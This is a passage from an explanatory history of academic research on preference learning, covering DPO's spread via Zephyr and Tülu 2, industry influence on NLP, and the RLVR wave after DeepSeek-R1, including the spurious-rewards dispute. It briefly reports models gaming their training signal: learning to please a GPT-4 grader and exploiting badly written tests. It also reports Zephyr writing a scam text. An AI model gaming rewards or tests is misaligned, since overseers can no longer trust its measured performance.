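| Tülu 2, 13B | 6.70 | 7.00 | 78.9% | 89.5% |
| Tülu 2, 70B | 7.49 | 7.89 | 86.6% | 95.1% |

The first row comes from Zephyr's developers, who also tested whether they needed DPO. When they trained the model to imitate UltraFeedback's best answers instead, its MT-Bench score fell to 6.19. The score fell to 4.76 when they used DPO without supervised fine-tuning first, partly because the model never properly learned the format of a conversation.

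GPT-4 supplied the preferences and also scored the tests, so the gains partly show that the models had learned to write answers that GPT-4 rates highly. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledged that GPT-4 favours models trained on its own output. The largest Tülu 2 model's answers became about 40% longer after DPO. The model's average over a wider set of tests fell slightly, from 73.8 to 72.1, mainly because its score for answering questions in languages other than English dropped from 53.6 to 35.8. The Tülu developers attributed this drop to training data that were mostly in English.

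Lambert, who worked on both projects, says the breakthrough depended on finding a lower learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step moves the model. Zephyr's learning rate for DPO was 0.0000005, a fortieth of its peak rate for supervised fine-tuning. Christopher Manning, one of DPO's inventors, thanked Lambert for "saving DPO". The Tülu paper also reports that stable training required the low rate.

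The learning rate can't be the only explanation, though. Rafailov and colleagues' default in the original paper was 0.000001, only twice Zephyr's rate. Teams whose early attempts failed may have used rates closer to those for supervised fine-tuning. Mistral 7B and UltraFeedback also appeared within weeks of Zephyr, and no one seems to have tested how well DPO would have worked that summer with the right learning rate and the older datasets. Someone who found a setting might also naturally remember it as the crucial step.

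DPO let small groups avoid PPO's engineering. The Zephyr and Tülu 2 teams also published their models, data, code and settings, so anyone who wanted to try a change to DPO could start from a recipe that worked. DPO spread for these reasons, not because it produced the best chat model. Xwin-LM, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained with PPO, scored 95.6% on AlpacaEval, about the same as Tülu 2.

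This is a good example of resources determining which method people used. A strong idea with published experiments saw limited use for about five months, then spread quickly once a dataset and a working recipe were available. But that spread came too late to explain why academic research began to grow. Movva and colleagues' paper counts already show a steep rise, and they end before UltraFeedback, Mistral 7B or Zephyr appeared.

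### The software lottery

Researchers in natural language processing had seen something like this before. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 of them for about an hour each between November 2022 and May 2023. Roughly two thirds worked at universities. The interviews covered the whole field, but OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 during that period, and interviewees often mentioned them.

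Sara Hooker had argued that research ideas succeed partly because they suit the available hardware. Gururaja and colleagues applied this argument to software and called the effect a software lottery. One of their interviewees said that "things that software makes easy, people are going to do". Another recalled spending about 90% of the time re-implementing other people's papers before shared libraries became common. The time new students needed to get started had since fallen from six months to a few weeks.

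The interviewers compared good software to a grant, because it lets a group do work it would otherwise lack the resources to do. It also makes other work harder by comparison. A student with TRL and UltraFeedback can test a new version of DPO by changing a few lines of the loss function. To study how people's preferences change over a long conversation, the same student would have to recruit people and build a system for collecting their judgements.

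Interviewees also said that after an important paper, many researchers regularly start with easy work, applying the method to new tasks or making obvious changes to it. They called this "land grab stuff" and "picking the low-hanging fruit". Once those papers stop being surprising, more researchers study the method's flaws. Most interviewees considered the easy work low-status, though some said it was useful for finding out which obvious ideas fail.

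DPO fits this pattern well. Lambert describes 2024 as a year of never-ending DPO variants, and Meng and colleagues found that many of them did no better than well-tuned DPO. But the interviews could not have covered this, because they ended in the month the DPO paper appeared. The interviewees had all published at least three papers and mostly worked in North America, so the study also provides little evidence about students or about researchers in Asia, where much of the growth in language-model papers occurred.

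BERT, the language model Google released for free in 2018, is the best precedent for many researchers taking up a topic because resources were available. By 2021, 46.7% of papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language research, cited it. But BERT was a single download that ran on modest hardware and immediately improved scores on tests researchers already used, whereas RLHF was much harder to run and lowered some of those scores.

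### Dependence on companies

Academics were already used to building on what companies released. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) examined a random sample of 100 of the 829 main papers from EMNLP 2022, a leading language conference whose papers were submitted before ChatGPT came out. Of those 100, 87 used a pre-trained model, including 43 of the 50 written only by university authors.

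Aitken and colleagues then looked up who had produced the models, datasets and earlier best results that each paper relied on. More than half of those from 2022 had an author at a company, compared with 13.3% of papers in the ACL Anthology that year. Companies' work therefore appeared over three times as often as that share would suggest.

That comparison probably exaggerates the dependence. Of the EMNLP papers in the sample, 44% had a company author themselves, so company authors were much more common at this leading conference than in the archive as a whole. A little over half is not much higher than 44%. The figure for pre-trained models is harder to explain this way, since academics produced very few of the models that nearly everyone used.

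Aitken and colleagues cautioned that this doesn't prove companies had captured the field. Proving it would require knowing what academics would have studied without the companies' models. Academics may simply have used the best tools available, as scientists in other fields do.

Companies supplied most of the important data, models and software for RLHF research. OpenAI and Anthropic published the first large sets of comparisons, Meta and Mistral released the base models, and Hugging Face and Microsoft released much of the software. Universities, nonprofits and volunteers contributed RL4LMs, the Stanford dataset, OpenAssistant and UltraFeedback. Companies therefore affected what academics could study even without a direct say in it, and academics had few alternatives if a company stopped publishing.

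### Did shared datasets narrow the questions?

The shared datasets probably pushed research towards some questions and away from others, most clearly in how researchers compared training methods. DPO and its variants need only a fixed collection of pairs, but researchers can't use such a collection to study what happens when people judge the policy's current answers and training continues from there. Lambert's *Preference Data* cites research which found that comparisons of a model's own answers are particularly important for effective RLHF, more so than the popular collections of answers from many different models.

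Groups that used the same data also shared its gaps. UltraFeedback has no score for whether an answer is harmful, and Tunstall and colleagues said they hadn't considered safety. When they asked Zephyr for a scam text message, it produced one that requested bank details, followed by a note that the message was for educational purposes. A group that started with UltraFeedback could easily spend years studying RLHF as a way to do well on chat benchmarks, without addressing the safety questions behind OpenAI's early work.

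Reusing an open dataset could also distort test results. UltraFeedback included prompts from TruthfulQA, a common test of whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. The Tülu developers noticed this and left the test out when they compared models trained on UltraFeedback, but anyone who didn't check could have reported gains in truthfulness that came from training on the test's questions.

Without the open datasets, many groups would have done no experiments on preferences, and results from different papers would have been even harder to compare. The datasets' limits didn't stop researchers from studying length bias, voting rules and disagreement between labelers. OpenAI's private data were also narrow, because so few people had supplied the judgements.

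Few new datasets of human preferences followed, which may be the larger problem. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected the data. The largest recent releases of human comparisons came from the chip company Nvidia. Labelling companies' contracts often forbid customers from publishing the data they buy, and many new teams avoid the expense by using AI feedback or someone else's reward model. Researchers who want to know where people disagree with GPT-4, or with one another, often still have to collect the judgements themselves, as PRISM did.

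## Did academics follow the commercial success of chat assistants?

Commercial success is probably the main reason so many academics started working on chat assistants in 2023, but it doesn't fully explain why some of them chose RLHF. Commercial success also includes several influences that would affect researchers differently. Public attention should attract people from many fields within weeks and draw them to whatever outsiders are asking about. Money should influence people more slowly, because grants take months to award, and should mainly affect those with ties to companies. The prospect of a job, however, can change a student's plans much sooner. If ChatGPT made older research topics pointless, established language researchers should have changed topics while roboticists carried on with theirs.

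### The weeks after the launch

In 2025 Quanta Magazine published an oral history of these years, based on interviews with 19 current and former NLP researchers. Iz Beltagy, of the Allen Institute for AI, remembered dread and confusion at the EMNLP conference, which took place a week after ChatGPT's release. People kept asking one another what was left to work on, and someone asked whether this would be the last NLP conference.

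A few days after Nazneen Rajani gave a keynote at EMNLP, her manager at Hugging Face, one of its founders, told her that the company had dismissed some of its research staff. The rest would work on either pre-training, which produces a base model, or post-training, and he advised her to pick one if she wanted to stay. Rajani said researchers there had mostly chosen their own projects until then. She became one of the first people to obtain data for an open reproduction of ChatGPT and wrote what she called "the recipe book for it". She says this led to a good first round of investment in her start-up, Collinear AI.

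Money clearly mattered in Rajani's case, to her employer and later to her investors. But universities, unlike companies, mostly can't tell their staff what to work on. Hugging Face's reaction to ChatGPT may still have affected academics indirectly, through some of the free resources they relied on, since the company later built Zephyr and many university groups used its TRL library.

In universities, students felt most of the pressure. Christopher Callison-Burch, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, said some doctoral students formed support groups. Liam Dugan, a student there, recalled that many who had started their dissertations had to change direction sharply, though no one he knew quit. One of Ray Mooney's students at the University of Texas at Austin thought about leaving because the important work might now be happening in companies.

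ChatGPT also suddenly brought researchers media attention. The linguist Emily Bender counted only five working days without media contact between January and June 2023. Ellie Pavlick, of Brown University, had spoken to a journalist at most twice before ChatGPT, and afterwards she appeared on the television programme *60 Minutes*. She thinks the attention changed how researchers write, and that they often choose titles to interest journalists or Silicon Valley enthusiasts instead of professors.

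Interviews like these can show that something happened to particular people, but not how often it happened. Quanta Magazine chose the 19 interviewees and edited their comments, and researchers whose work continued undisturbed would have had less of a story to tell. The interviewees were recalling events from more than two years earlier. At least seven of them worked at companies by the time of publication, some while also holding a university job.

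None of the 19 mentions RLHF or human feedback in the published interviews, though Rajani's remark about post-training comes closest. Beltagy responded to ChatGPT by helping to build open language models from scratch. Yejin Choi studied why models that seemed good at multiplication failed on longer numbers. At EMNLP in December 2023, Dugan found that the work on display was "just prompting and evaluation of language models". The interviews are therefore good evidence that researchers moved towards chat assistants, but RLHF was only one of the topics they could then choose to study.

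Paper counts from Movva and colleagues show a similar pattern. Language-model research as a whole grew quickly in 2023, and the share of it on human feedback roughly quadrupled. Public attention to chat assistants could explain much of the overall growth, but it doesn't explain why researchers chose human feedback over other topics. The obvious candidate is OpenAI's statement that it had trained ChatGPT this way.

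### Topics that no longer seemed worth studying

R. Thomas McCoy, a linguist at Yale, said that researchers are used to losing a project when someone else publishes first, but that ChatGPT did this to entire types of research. Christopher Potts, at Stanford, had worked a lot on sentiment classification, which means deciding whether a sentence expresses a positive or negative emotion. He says such questions are now peripheral. Researchers in that position needed a new topic, and RLHF was new to most people and had many open problems.

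But language researchers had been through something similar in 2020. Callison-Burch, who had early access to GPT-3, had what he called a "career-existential crisis" when he realised that he could probably reproduce in a month what had taken one of his students five years. No wave of RLHF research followed. Far fewer people could use GPT-3 then, and OpenAI hadn't trained it with human feedback, so researchers had no particular reason to study the method. People who lose a topic look for another, but they need some other reason to choose RLHF.

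*First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Fleisig and colleagues, 2023) describes an older precedent. In 2005, Franz Och of Google gave a talk about a translation system trained on more than a trillion words with over a thousand processor cores. One of the paper's authors, who attended, remembers professors panicking about their grant applications and students despairing over unfinished dissertations. Yet academic research on translation continued. Universities pooled their work and wrote more efficient software, and in 2013 an academic group with modest hardware convincingly won a public competition in translation into English.

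Paper counts suggest that older research topics did decline after ChatGPT, but more slowly than people remember. Khanbayov and Kurban found that papers on neural machine translation at ACL, another leading language conference, peaked at 64 in 2019 and have stayed roughly flat since 2022. The conference's total nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025, so translation's share fell by almost two thirds. Papers on older tasks such as working out which noun a pronoun refers to also levelled off or declined. Between 2022 and 2025, ACL papers labelled "large language models" rose from 5 to 447.

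Translation research peaked in 2019, before even GPT-3, so ChatGPT can't have started the decline. Researchers whom ChatGPT displaced from other NLP topics can't account for the whole wave of language-model papers either, because half of the first authors on those papers in 2023 had never published in NLP. Public attention explains their arrival better than displacement does.

### Company money before ChatGPT

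NLP researchers were worried about company influence before ChatGPT. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey, run in May and June 2022, of people who had published at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. Among those who took a side, 74% agreed that private firms had too much influence over the field's direction, and 82% expected companies to produce the most-cited papers of the next ten years. Respondents underestimated the share holding each view by more than 15 percentage points.

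Among university researchers, 82% were worried, compared with 58% of company researchers. The 327 respondents were about 5% of the people who qualified, and 58% of the respondents were in the United States, although Americans made up about 35% of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) membership. Many respondents had found the survey through Twitter. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the survey strongly suggests that academics already felt pressure from companies before ChatGPT.

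Many of them also had financial ties to companies. Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues (2023), in *The Elephant in the Room*, examined 78,187 language papers and found that the share with at least one author at a large technology company rose from 5% in 2017 to 14% in 2022. They also looked up the careers of 681 authors from the ACL conference in 2022. Among those with enough information online, the results were as follows:

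| Region | Faculty who had received company funding | Students with a company scholarship or internship |
|---|---|---|
| All regions | 66% | 74% |
| United States | 72% | 81% |
| China | 69% | 75% |
| Europe | 38% | 65% |

The analysis of papers covered only the 100 largest listed technology companies, so it left out private ones such as OpenAI and Hugging Face. The figures for individual researchers come from one conference, and people with company ties may be more or less likely to put their CVs online.

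American and Chinese faculty were almost equally likely to have had company funding, but between 2019 and 2024, output of English-language articles on language models grew more than twice as fast in China as in the United States. This suggests that company funding did not drive the growth, because if it had, output should have grown at similar rates in both countries. The test is rough, since China started from a lower base and governments also fund research.

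*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) measured funding directly, using the acknowledgements in about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share that acknowledged company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. These are minimum figures, since authors don't always acknowledge their funders. Between 2018 and 2022, public and non-profit bodies funded about five times as many papers as companies did.

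Company funding at these conferences was, if anything, falling slightly just before the RLHF wave. The data end in 2022, so we can't tell from them whether it rose again after ChatGPT. But papers usually acknowledge grants that began a year or more earlier, so grants made after ChatGPT's release are very unlikely to have produced the papers of early 2023.

By the study's measure, 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none. This gives ambitious academics a reason to work on what companies care about, even without company funding. But companies may also fund people whose papers would have been highly cited anyway.

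There is some evidence that company involvement affects which subjects people study. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) summarises research finding that AI papers with company authors increasingly concentrate on a limited set of tasks and methods. This concentration could have helped RLHF after companies adopted it, but it had developed over years, while RLHF papers multiplied within months.

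### Grants and jobs

The best-known grants for alignment research came too late to start the rise in academic research. OpenAI announced $10 million of Superalignment grants in December 2023, three months after Movva and colleagues' data ended. The grants funded outside research on controlling AI systems more capable than people, including fellowships for graduate students. They may have kept some groups working on human feedback, but they also covered other subjects, such as interpretability. Ten million dollars would pay for only about 20 labelling contracts of the size Lambert describes.

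Job prospects could have influenced research faster. Three quarters of the students in Abdalla and colleagues' sample had already held a company scholarship or internship, so they had some idea of what employers wanted. A student who heard in December 2022 that Hugging Face now wanted people to work on pre-training or post-training could start a suitable project the next week. Post-training was the more practical choice, since few universities could afford to build a large base model.

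Some researchers moved to companies. Samuel Bowman, an associate professor at New York University when BERT came out, later joined Anthropic. Julian Michael, who ran the 2022 survey with Bowman and others, went on to lead a laboratory at Scale AI and told Quanta Magazine, "I'm an AI alignment researcher now." Neither says in the interviews that salary was the reason, and Bowman says that well before ChatGPT he was interested in where larger models might lead. To separate salary from interest as motives, a researcher would need to know whether students changed topic before or after applying for company jobs.

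### Preference learning for robots

Robotics helps separate ChatGPT's effect from a general growth of interest in learning from human judgements, because roboticists were using human comparisons well before 2022 and had no mass-market chat product. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, 2019) reported a user study in which people preferred training that combined demonstrations with comparisons to a standard method based on demonstrations alone. *APReL* (2021) gave roboticists a free software library for learning from comparisons.

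The usual statistical method is called difference-in-differences. In symbols:

effect = (A after − A before) − (B after − B before)

One way to test an event's effect is to compare a group that it should have affected with a similar group that it should not have. *Academic collaboration on large language model studies increases overall* (2024) used this method to test whether ChatGPT changed who works with whom. It compared papers on language models with other papers and found that collaborations became more varied in computer science and social science but less varied in economics. When the groups differ greatly in size, as language models and robotics do, it makes more sense to compare how many times larger each one became.

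*Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists 44 published papers on preference learning, which give a rough count for robotics. The list excludes work on language models and purely theoretical papers. Most of the listed papers are about real or simulated robots, and some are about other control problems. The list includes 4 papers from 2021, 8 from 2022, 13 from 2023 and 14 from 2024.

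The table compares 2023 with the average for the previous five years. The 2023 language-model figures are yearly rates based on Movva and colleagues' data up to early September.

| Papers | Yearly average, 2018–2022 | 2023 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback, language models | 14 | About 260 | 19-fold |
| Preference learning, no language models | 3 | 13 | 4.3-fold |
| All language-model research | 2,100 | About 9,400 | 4.5-fold |
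| Everything at five large AI conferences | 6,410 | 12,121 | 1.9-fold |

Preference learning outside language models grew faster than AI research in general, but far less than it did within language models. It also doubled between 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT could have had any effect. At least four of the 13 papers from 2023 were finished before ChatGPT came out. Three appeared at ICRA, a robotics conference whose deadline was in September 2022, and the fourth was already public that summer. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, a review presented at a 2022 conference, noted that the field "has gained more focus in recent years".

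The list is a convenience sample, and some of its growth comes from how its compilers built it. They searched with Google and looked through papers that cited popular earlier work, including PEBBLE, which came out in 2021. This would favour recent papers, so the true growth outside language models may have been smaller. But published papers lag behind the preprints that Movva and colleagues counted. Using 2024 instead of 2023 allows for some of that lag and gives a 4.7-fold increase, although the list may be incomplete for 2024.

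Robotics also differs from language in ways that have nothing to do with ChatGPT. Comparing clips of a robot is slow, and each comparison provides little information. Clips from a single policy are also too alike to make good comparisons, according to an abstract in IEEE Robotics and Automation Magazine about a method called DAPPER. But roboticists follow the news too, so ChatGPT may have influenced them. Two papers on the list have "reinforcement learning from human feedback" in their titles, and both came out after ChatGPT.

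Audio research is a second comparison. *Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications* reviewed about 500 papers and found only 30 that applied preference learning to audio tasks. Those published before 2021 mostly ranked recordings by emotion, while later ones turned to generating sound with RLHF. Judging generated speech or music is a lot like judging generated text, so the method alone can't explain why RLHF became so popular with language researchers.

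Roboticists took up preference learning more slowly than language researchers did, so something specific to language models caused most of the wave of academic research. It could have been ChatGPT, InstructGPT's results or the free LLaMA models. The comparison with robotics doesn't rule out the free models. The stronger evidence against them is that earlier free releases had drawn in so few academics.

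### Following a product that people use

Academics who moved to studying chat assistants can argue that this was sensible because a method's faults matter more when many people use it. In 2020 the labelers' preference for long summaries was a technical nuisance for a few researchers, but after ChatGPT a similar bias affected what millions of people read. McCoy says he would most enjoy studying unusual features of grammar, but he is happy to work on AI because it is one of the most impactful things he can do with his skills.

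Kalika Bali, at Microsoft Research India, told Quanta Magazine that after ChatGPT came out, many people in India planned to let language models work in English and translate the output. But a mathematics problem about dividing a key lime pie means little to most people in India, even in correct Hindi. Bali became more interested in making models account for such differences, a question worth studying even though a commercial product led her to it.

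Saphra and colleagues make a similar argument from the history of translation. They recommend working on problems that remain after a company has built the largest system, such as how to measure quality. Asking people which output they prefer isn't enough, they argue, because careless ways of asking reward superficial features. They advise measuring whether an output helps someone complete a real task. A university group can do this without training a large model, and the result would be useful to anyone collecting comparisons.

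This defence justifies finding out where reward models go wrong, but it is a much weaker justification for another variant of DPO that gains a point on a benchmark. Anna Rogers, at the IT University of Copenhagen, stopped seeing the point of building another benchmark after GPT-3, because testing a company's model was "product testing for free". McCoy also worries that many researchers study systems whose training data they can't see, which makes it hard to explain what they find.

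Researchers also follow trends when no product justifies doing so. Rogers recalled that after Google released BERT, her research group decided it would have to work on BERT because everyone else was. As a young postdoc, she accepted this. Some researchers who took up RLHF in 2023 probably did so for the same reason and thought about its importance later.

Research on social media suggests that studying a popular product doesn't always lead academics to its most important faults. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that 49% of published research in that field had ties to industry. These ties were especially common in work on how users share misinformation and rare in work on how the platforms operate, which would be likely to reveal the companies' own faults. There were nearly twice as many papers on the first topic. The difference may have causes other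 than funding, and academics strongly criticised RLHF in public in its first year. But a similar study of RLHF could check whether researchers with company ties mostly work on making training cheaper and leave others to ask whose judgements a model should follow.

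## Did the same thing happen when laboratories turned to verifiable rewards?

The turn to verifiable rewards produced a second wave of research, faster than the first and easier to trace to particular releases. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that worked through hard problems step by step, but the company didn't explain how to train one. Other researchers had no proven method until January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 with its weights (the trained parameters) and a description of how to train it. Groups began publishing replications within weeks. This suggests that a strong result isn't enough to start a wave of research without a method people can use, but R1 also brought a popular app and a stock-market shock, which may have drawn researchers too.

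### A program in place of the reward model

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps most of the third stage of RLHF but uses a program to score the answers. In mathematics, the program compares the model's final answer with the known one. In coding, it runs the model's code against a set of tests. The objective that *DéjàQ* (2026) gives for RLVR is the one OpenAI used for language models in 2019, including the KL penalty, except that the reward is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it doesn't.

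A program gives the same score every time and costs almost nothing to run. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, adds that such a program is hard to game as long as passing the check is the real goal. Flattery doesn't affect a program that checks arithmetic, but a model can exploit badly written tests.

Many groups combine RLVR with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in early 2024 with its DeepSeekMath model. GRPO does without PPO's value model. It has the policy write several answers to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average:

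advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the policy writes four answers to a problem and only the first is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or 1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.58. Training makes the right answer more likely and the others less likely. If three of the four were right, each right answer would get 0.58 and the wrong one would get −1.73. A rare success on a hard problem therefore has a large effect, and so does a rare failure on an easy one. If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem.

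The formula is close to RLOO, the simpler alternative to PPO that Cohere's researchers had tested for RLHF. It is also crude. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that every word in an answer gets the same advantage, so if the model makes a mistake and later corrects it, GRPO rewards the mistake too. But a team that uses GRPO and a program to check answers needs neither a value model nor a reward model, and doesn't have to pay anyone to compare answers.

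### o1, Tülu 3 and R1

OpenAI said that it had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning and that the model's scores rose with more training and more time to think. Researchers could pay to use o1 but had to guess how it worked, because OpenAI hid the model's full reasoning from users and didn't publish the algorithm, the data or the rewards.

In November, the Allen Institute for AI released Tülu 3, along with its data, code and recipes. The accompanying paper, *Tulu 3* (2024), introduced RLVR by name as a new final stage of training. But RLVR was a small part of the project. Lambert, who worked on Tülu 3, says the three stages used about a million examples for supervised fine-tuning, a million comparisons of answers, and only 10,000 prompts for RLVR. RLVR improved skills such as mathematics without harming the others, but it didn't produce a model like o1.

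DeepSeek went further in January 2025. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reconstructs the project from the company's papers. DeepSeek's earlier reinforcement learning for reasoning had relied on supervised data that took a long time to gather, so the team asked whether a model could learn to reason without it. To create R1-Zero, they applied GRPO directly to a base model, DeepSeek-V3, and rewarded it only for correct answers in the right format. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote that models trained on checkable problems learn by themselves to break a problem into intermediate steps (quoted in Willison, 2025).

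DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages. It first fine-tuned the base model on worked examples of reasoning and then trained it with RLVR. It used the resulting model to build about 800,000 new examples, roughly three quarters of them about reasoning, for another round of supervised fine-tuning. The last stage combined verifiable rewards with reward models trained on preferences, so the best-known RLVR model also used preference learning.

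| Release | Date | What it demonstrated | What outsiders could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath | Early 2024 | Strong mathematics from a small model | The GRPO algorithm and the model's weights |
| o1 | September 2024 | Large gains on hard mathematics and coding | Paid access to the model |
| Tülu 3 | November 2024 | Modest gains from RLVR after other training | Weights, data, code and recipes |
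| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Performance comparable to o1's | Weights and a description of the method |

### The first hundred days

*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the replications that followed. DeepSeek did not release its training data or detailed settings, so other groups had to assemble their own. Many of them started with supervised fine-tuning, as they had after LLaMA in 2023. They collected problems, had R1 write out solutions, discarded the wrong ones and trained a smaller model to imitate the rest. The table shows how 32-billion-parameter models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family scored on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for secondary-school students.

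| Project | Training examples | Score on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own small model | 800,000 | 72.6% |
| AM | 1.4 million | 72.7% |
| Light-R1 | 76,000, then 3,600 harder ones | 73.0% |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1% |

The test has only 30 problems, so the top three scores are effectively the same. Within about three months, outsiders had matched DeepSeek's small model with data anyone could download. LIMO, whose name recalls the LIMA experiment of 2023, achieved much of that performance with fewer than a thousand examples. Many of the solutions in these datasets came from R1, just as Alpaca's had come from OpenAI's text-davinci-003, so the replications depended on DeepSeek's model as well as its paper.

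Even "verifiable" answers could be hard to check. When Bespoke Labs filtered R1's solutions with fixed rules, it kept only 25%. It then used GPT-4o-mini to judge the mathematics answers instead, and kept 73%. The rules had probably rejected many correct answers, although a language model may also accept some wrong ones.

Of the projects in the survey, only Light-R1 and LIMO reported checking properly for test questions in their training data. Light-R1's developers found that several of the other datasets, including OpenThoughts and Hugging Face's Open-R1, contained problems from MATH-500, a popular test of 500 competition problems.

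### What the gap suggests

If demonstrated results were enough to start a wave of research, work on RLVR should have grown in the autumn of 2024. The available counts don't break the period down finely enough to check this directly. In the Hugging Face sample that Du and colleagues studied, GRPO was already widespread by early 2025, and it helped make reinforcement learning the most common topic by the middle of the year. In late May, Rinesi's newsletter *Ten of the ideas, topics, and commonplaces that've been gaining steam* listed GRPO first among topics rising on arXiv.

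*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (2026), which covers methods that learn from little data, includes 109 papers from 2025, 8 from 2024 and 8 from all earlier years combined. The true increase could be smaller, because the selection may have favoured recent papers.

The popularity of GRPO is better evidence than these totals of where the researchers got their method. They couldn't have learned it from o1, because OpenAI hadn't said what algorithm it used. DeepSeekMath published GRPO nearly a year before R1, but most of them took it up only after R1. So a famous result or a published method alone seems not to have been enough. Tülu 3 is a weaker test because it came out only two months before R1 and its RLVR results were modest.

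Four months is also too short for a fair test of o1. If a project takes six months to a year, researchers who started because of o1 would have published in the spring or summer of 2025, alongside those who started because of R1. Some groups had probably been trying to reproduce o1 and switched to DeepSeek's method when it appeared. The speed of the replications suggests that having the weights and a published method saved researchers a lot of time, but it doesn't show why they became interested.

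R1 also drew attention outside research. DeepSeek's chat app reached the top of Apple's American download chart in late January, and on January 27 Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value as investors worried that cheaper training would reduce demand for its chips. In the first wave, the InstructGPT paper came out eight months before ChatGPT, and LLaMA almost three months after it. In the second, a strong result, a method, free weights and worldwide news coverage all came within about a week, so a researcher who started work on GRPO in February 2025 could have been responding to any of them.

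The second wave weakens the idea that academics turn to a method mainly because it needs little compute. R1's reinforcement learning took 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5% of what DeepSeek had used to train the base model. By 2026, according to Lambert, a single experiment on scaling up reinforcement learning could take 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. A DPO run for Zephyr had taken at most 64. Academics who couldn't work at DeepSeek's scale could still run GRPO on small models, and many chose the same ones, from Alibaba's Qwen family.

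### Random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues showed in *Spurious Rewards* (June 2025) how misleading that choice could be. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO but replaced the program's checks with rewards that contained less and less information about the right answer. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
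| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the model gave most often | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing, since rewards were random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Random rewards therefore produced almost three quarters of the improvement that checking the answers did. The same rewards mostly failed to improve other families of models. OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, improved significantly only when rewarded for correct answers, and some Llama models got worse with random rewards.

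Part of the explanation is that the Qwen model already tended to write out its reasoning as Python code, although it couldn't run it. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. The share of answers that used code rose from about 65% before training on the spurious rewards to about 90% after. Lambert, one of the paper's co-authors, also writes in the Interconnects newsletter post *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that much of the training simply got these models to use code more often.

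On average, random rewards push each answer up as often as down, so it is less obvious how they could teach the model anything, even a habit it already has. Shao and colleagues attributed the effect to PPO's limit on how far a word's probability can move in each batch, which GRPO keeps. With a limit of 20%, a word with a probability of 50% can rise to 60%, but a word at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Likely words can gain much more than unlikely ones, and over many batches this could strengthen whatever the model already tended to do.

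The finding cast doubt on much recent work. Shao and colleagues listed many papers that had relied mostly or entirely on Qwen models and retested two of the proposed methods. One rewarded the model for agreeing with its own most common answer, and the other trained it on a single example. Both improved Qwen models but, with few exceptions, did nothing for the others. A paper that tested a new reward only on Qwen might therefore have reported gains that random rewards would also produce.

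### The replies

A month later, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argued that Qwen had been trained on the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and answered 53.6% of the unfinished problems correctly. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. When the problems had been published after Qwen2.5 came out, Qwen completed none of them word for word and correctly answered only 2.0% of the unfinished versions.

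They then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised and repeated the training. Correct rewards steadily improved the model, random ones made training unstable without a reliable gain, and reversed ones quickly made the model worse. This is good evidence that RLVR with correct rewards teaches something or at least brings out a real ability. It is weaker evidence that memorisation explains all of the earlier result, because evaluating a long arithmetic expression is very different from solving a competition problem.

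Some of the apparent gains also came from testing the untrained model badly. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models scored much lower when questions were in the official chat format, which the models had never learned to use. Much of the improvement from training only returned the models to scores they could already reach without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu made a related criticism of several papers, arguing that a trained model should at least beat the original model with a good prompt before researchers claim better reasoning.

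In December, Chen and colleagues disputed both explanations. They calculated that the limit on each word's probability has too small an effect to teach the model anything by itself, and they found that random rewards also helped models outside the Qwen-Math family, including some Llama models. But they too relied mainly on MATH-500. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reported a still stranger result. A version of OLMo 2 trained with random rewards on prompts that asked it to solve a mathematics problem but contained random text in place of the problem. Its accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, but only when the prompts kept the instruction to do mathematics.

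*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviewed the dispute and concluded that the cause was still unknown, partly because the studies had used different prompts, settings and models. The studies agree that what a model already knows can matter more than the reward, and that almost any reward can look useful on a test released before the model. The second wave of research therefore had a problem much like that of the first, when GPT-4 both supplied the training data and graded the tests. In both waves, many results depended on peculiarities of the convenient tools that researchers shared.

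### Preference learning in 2026

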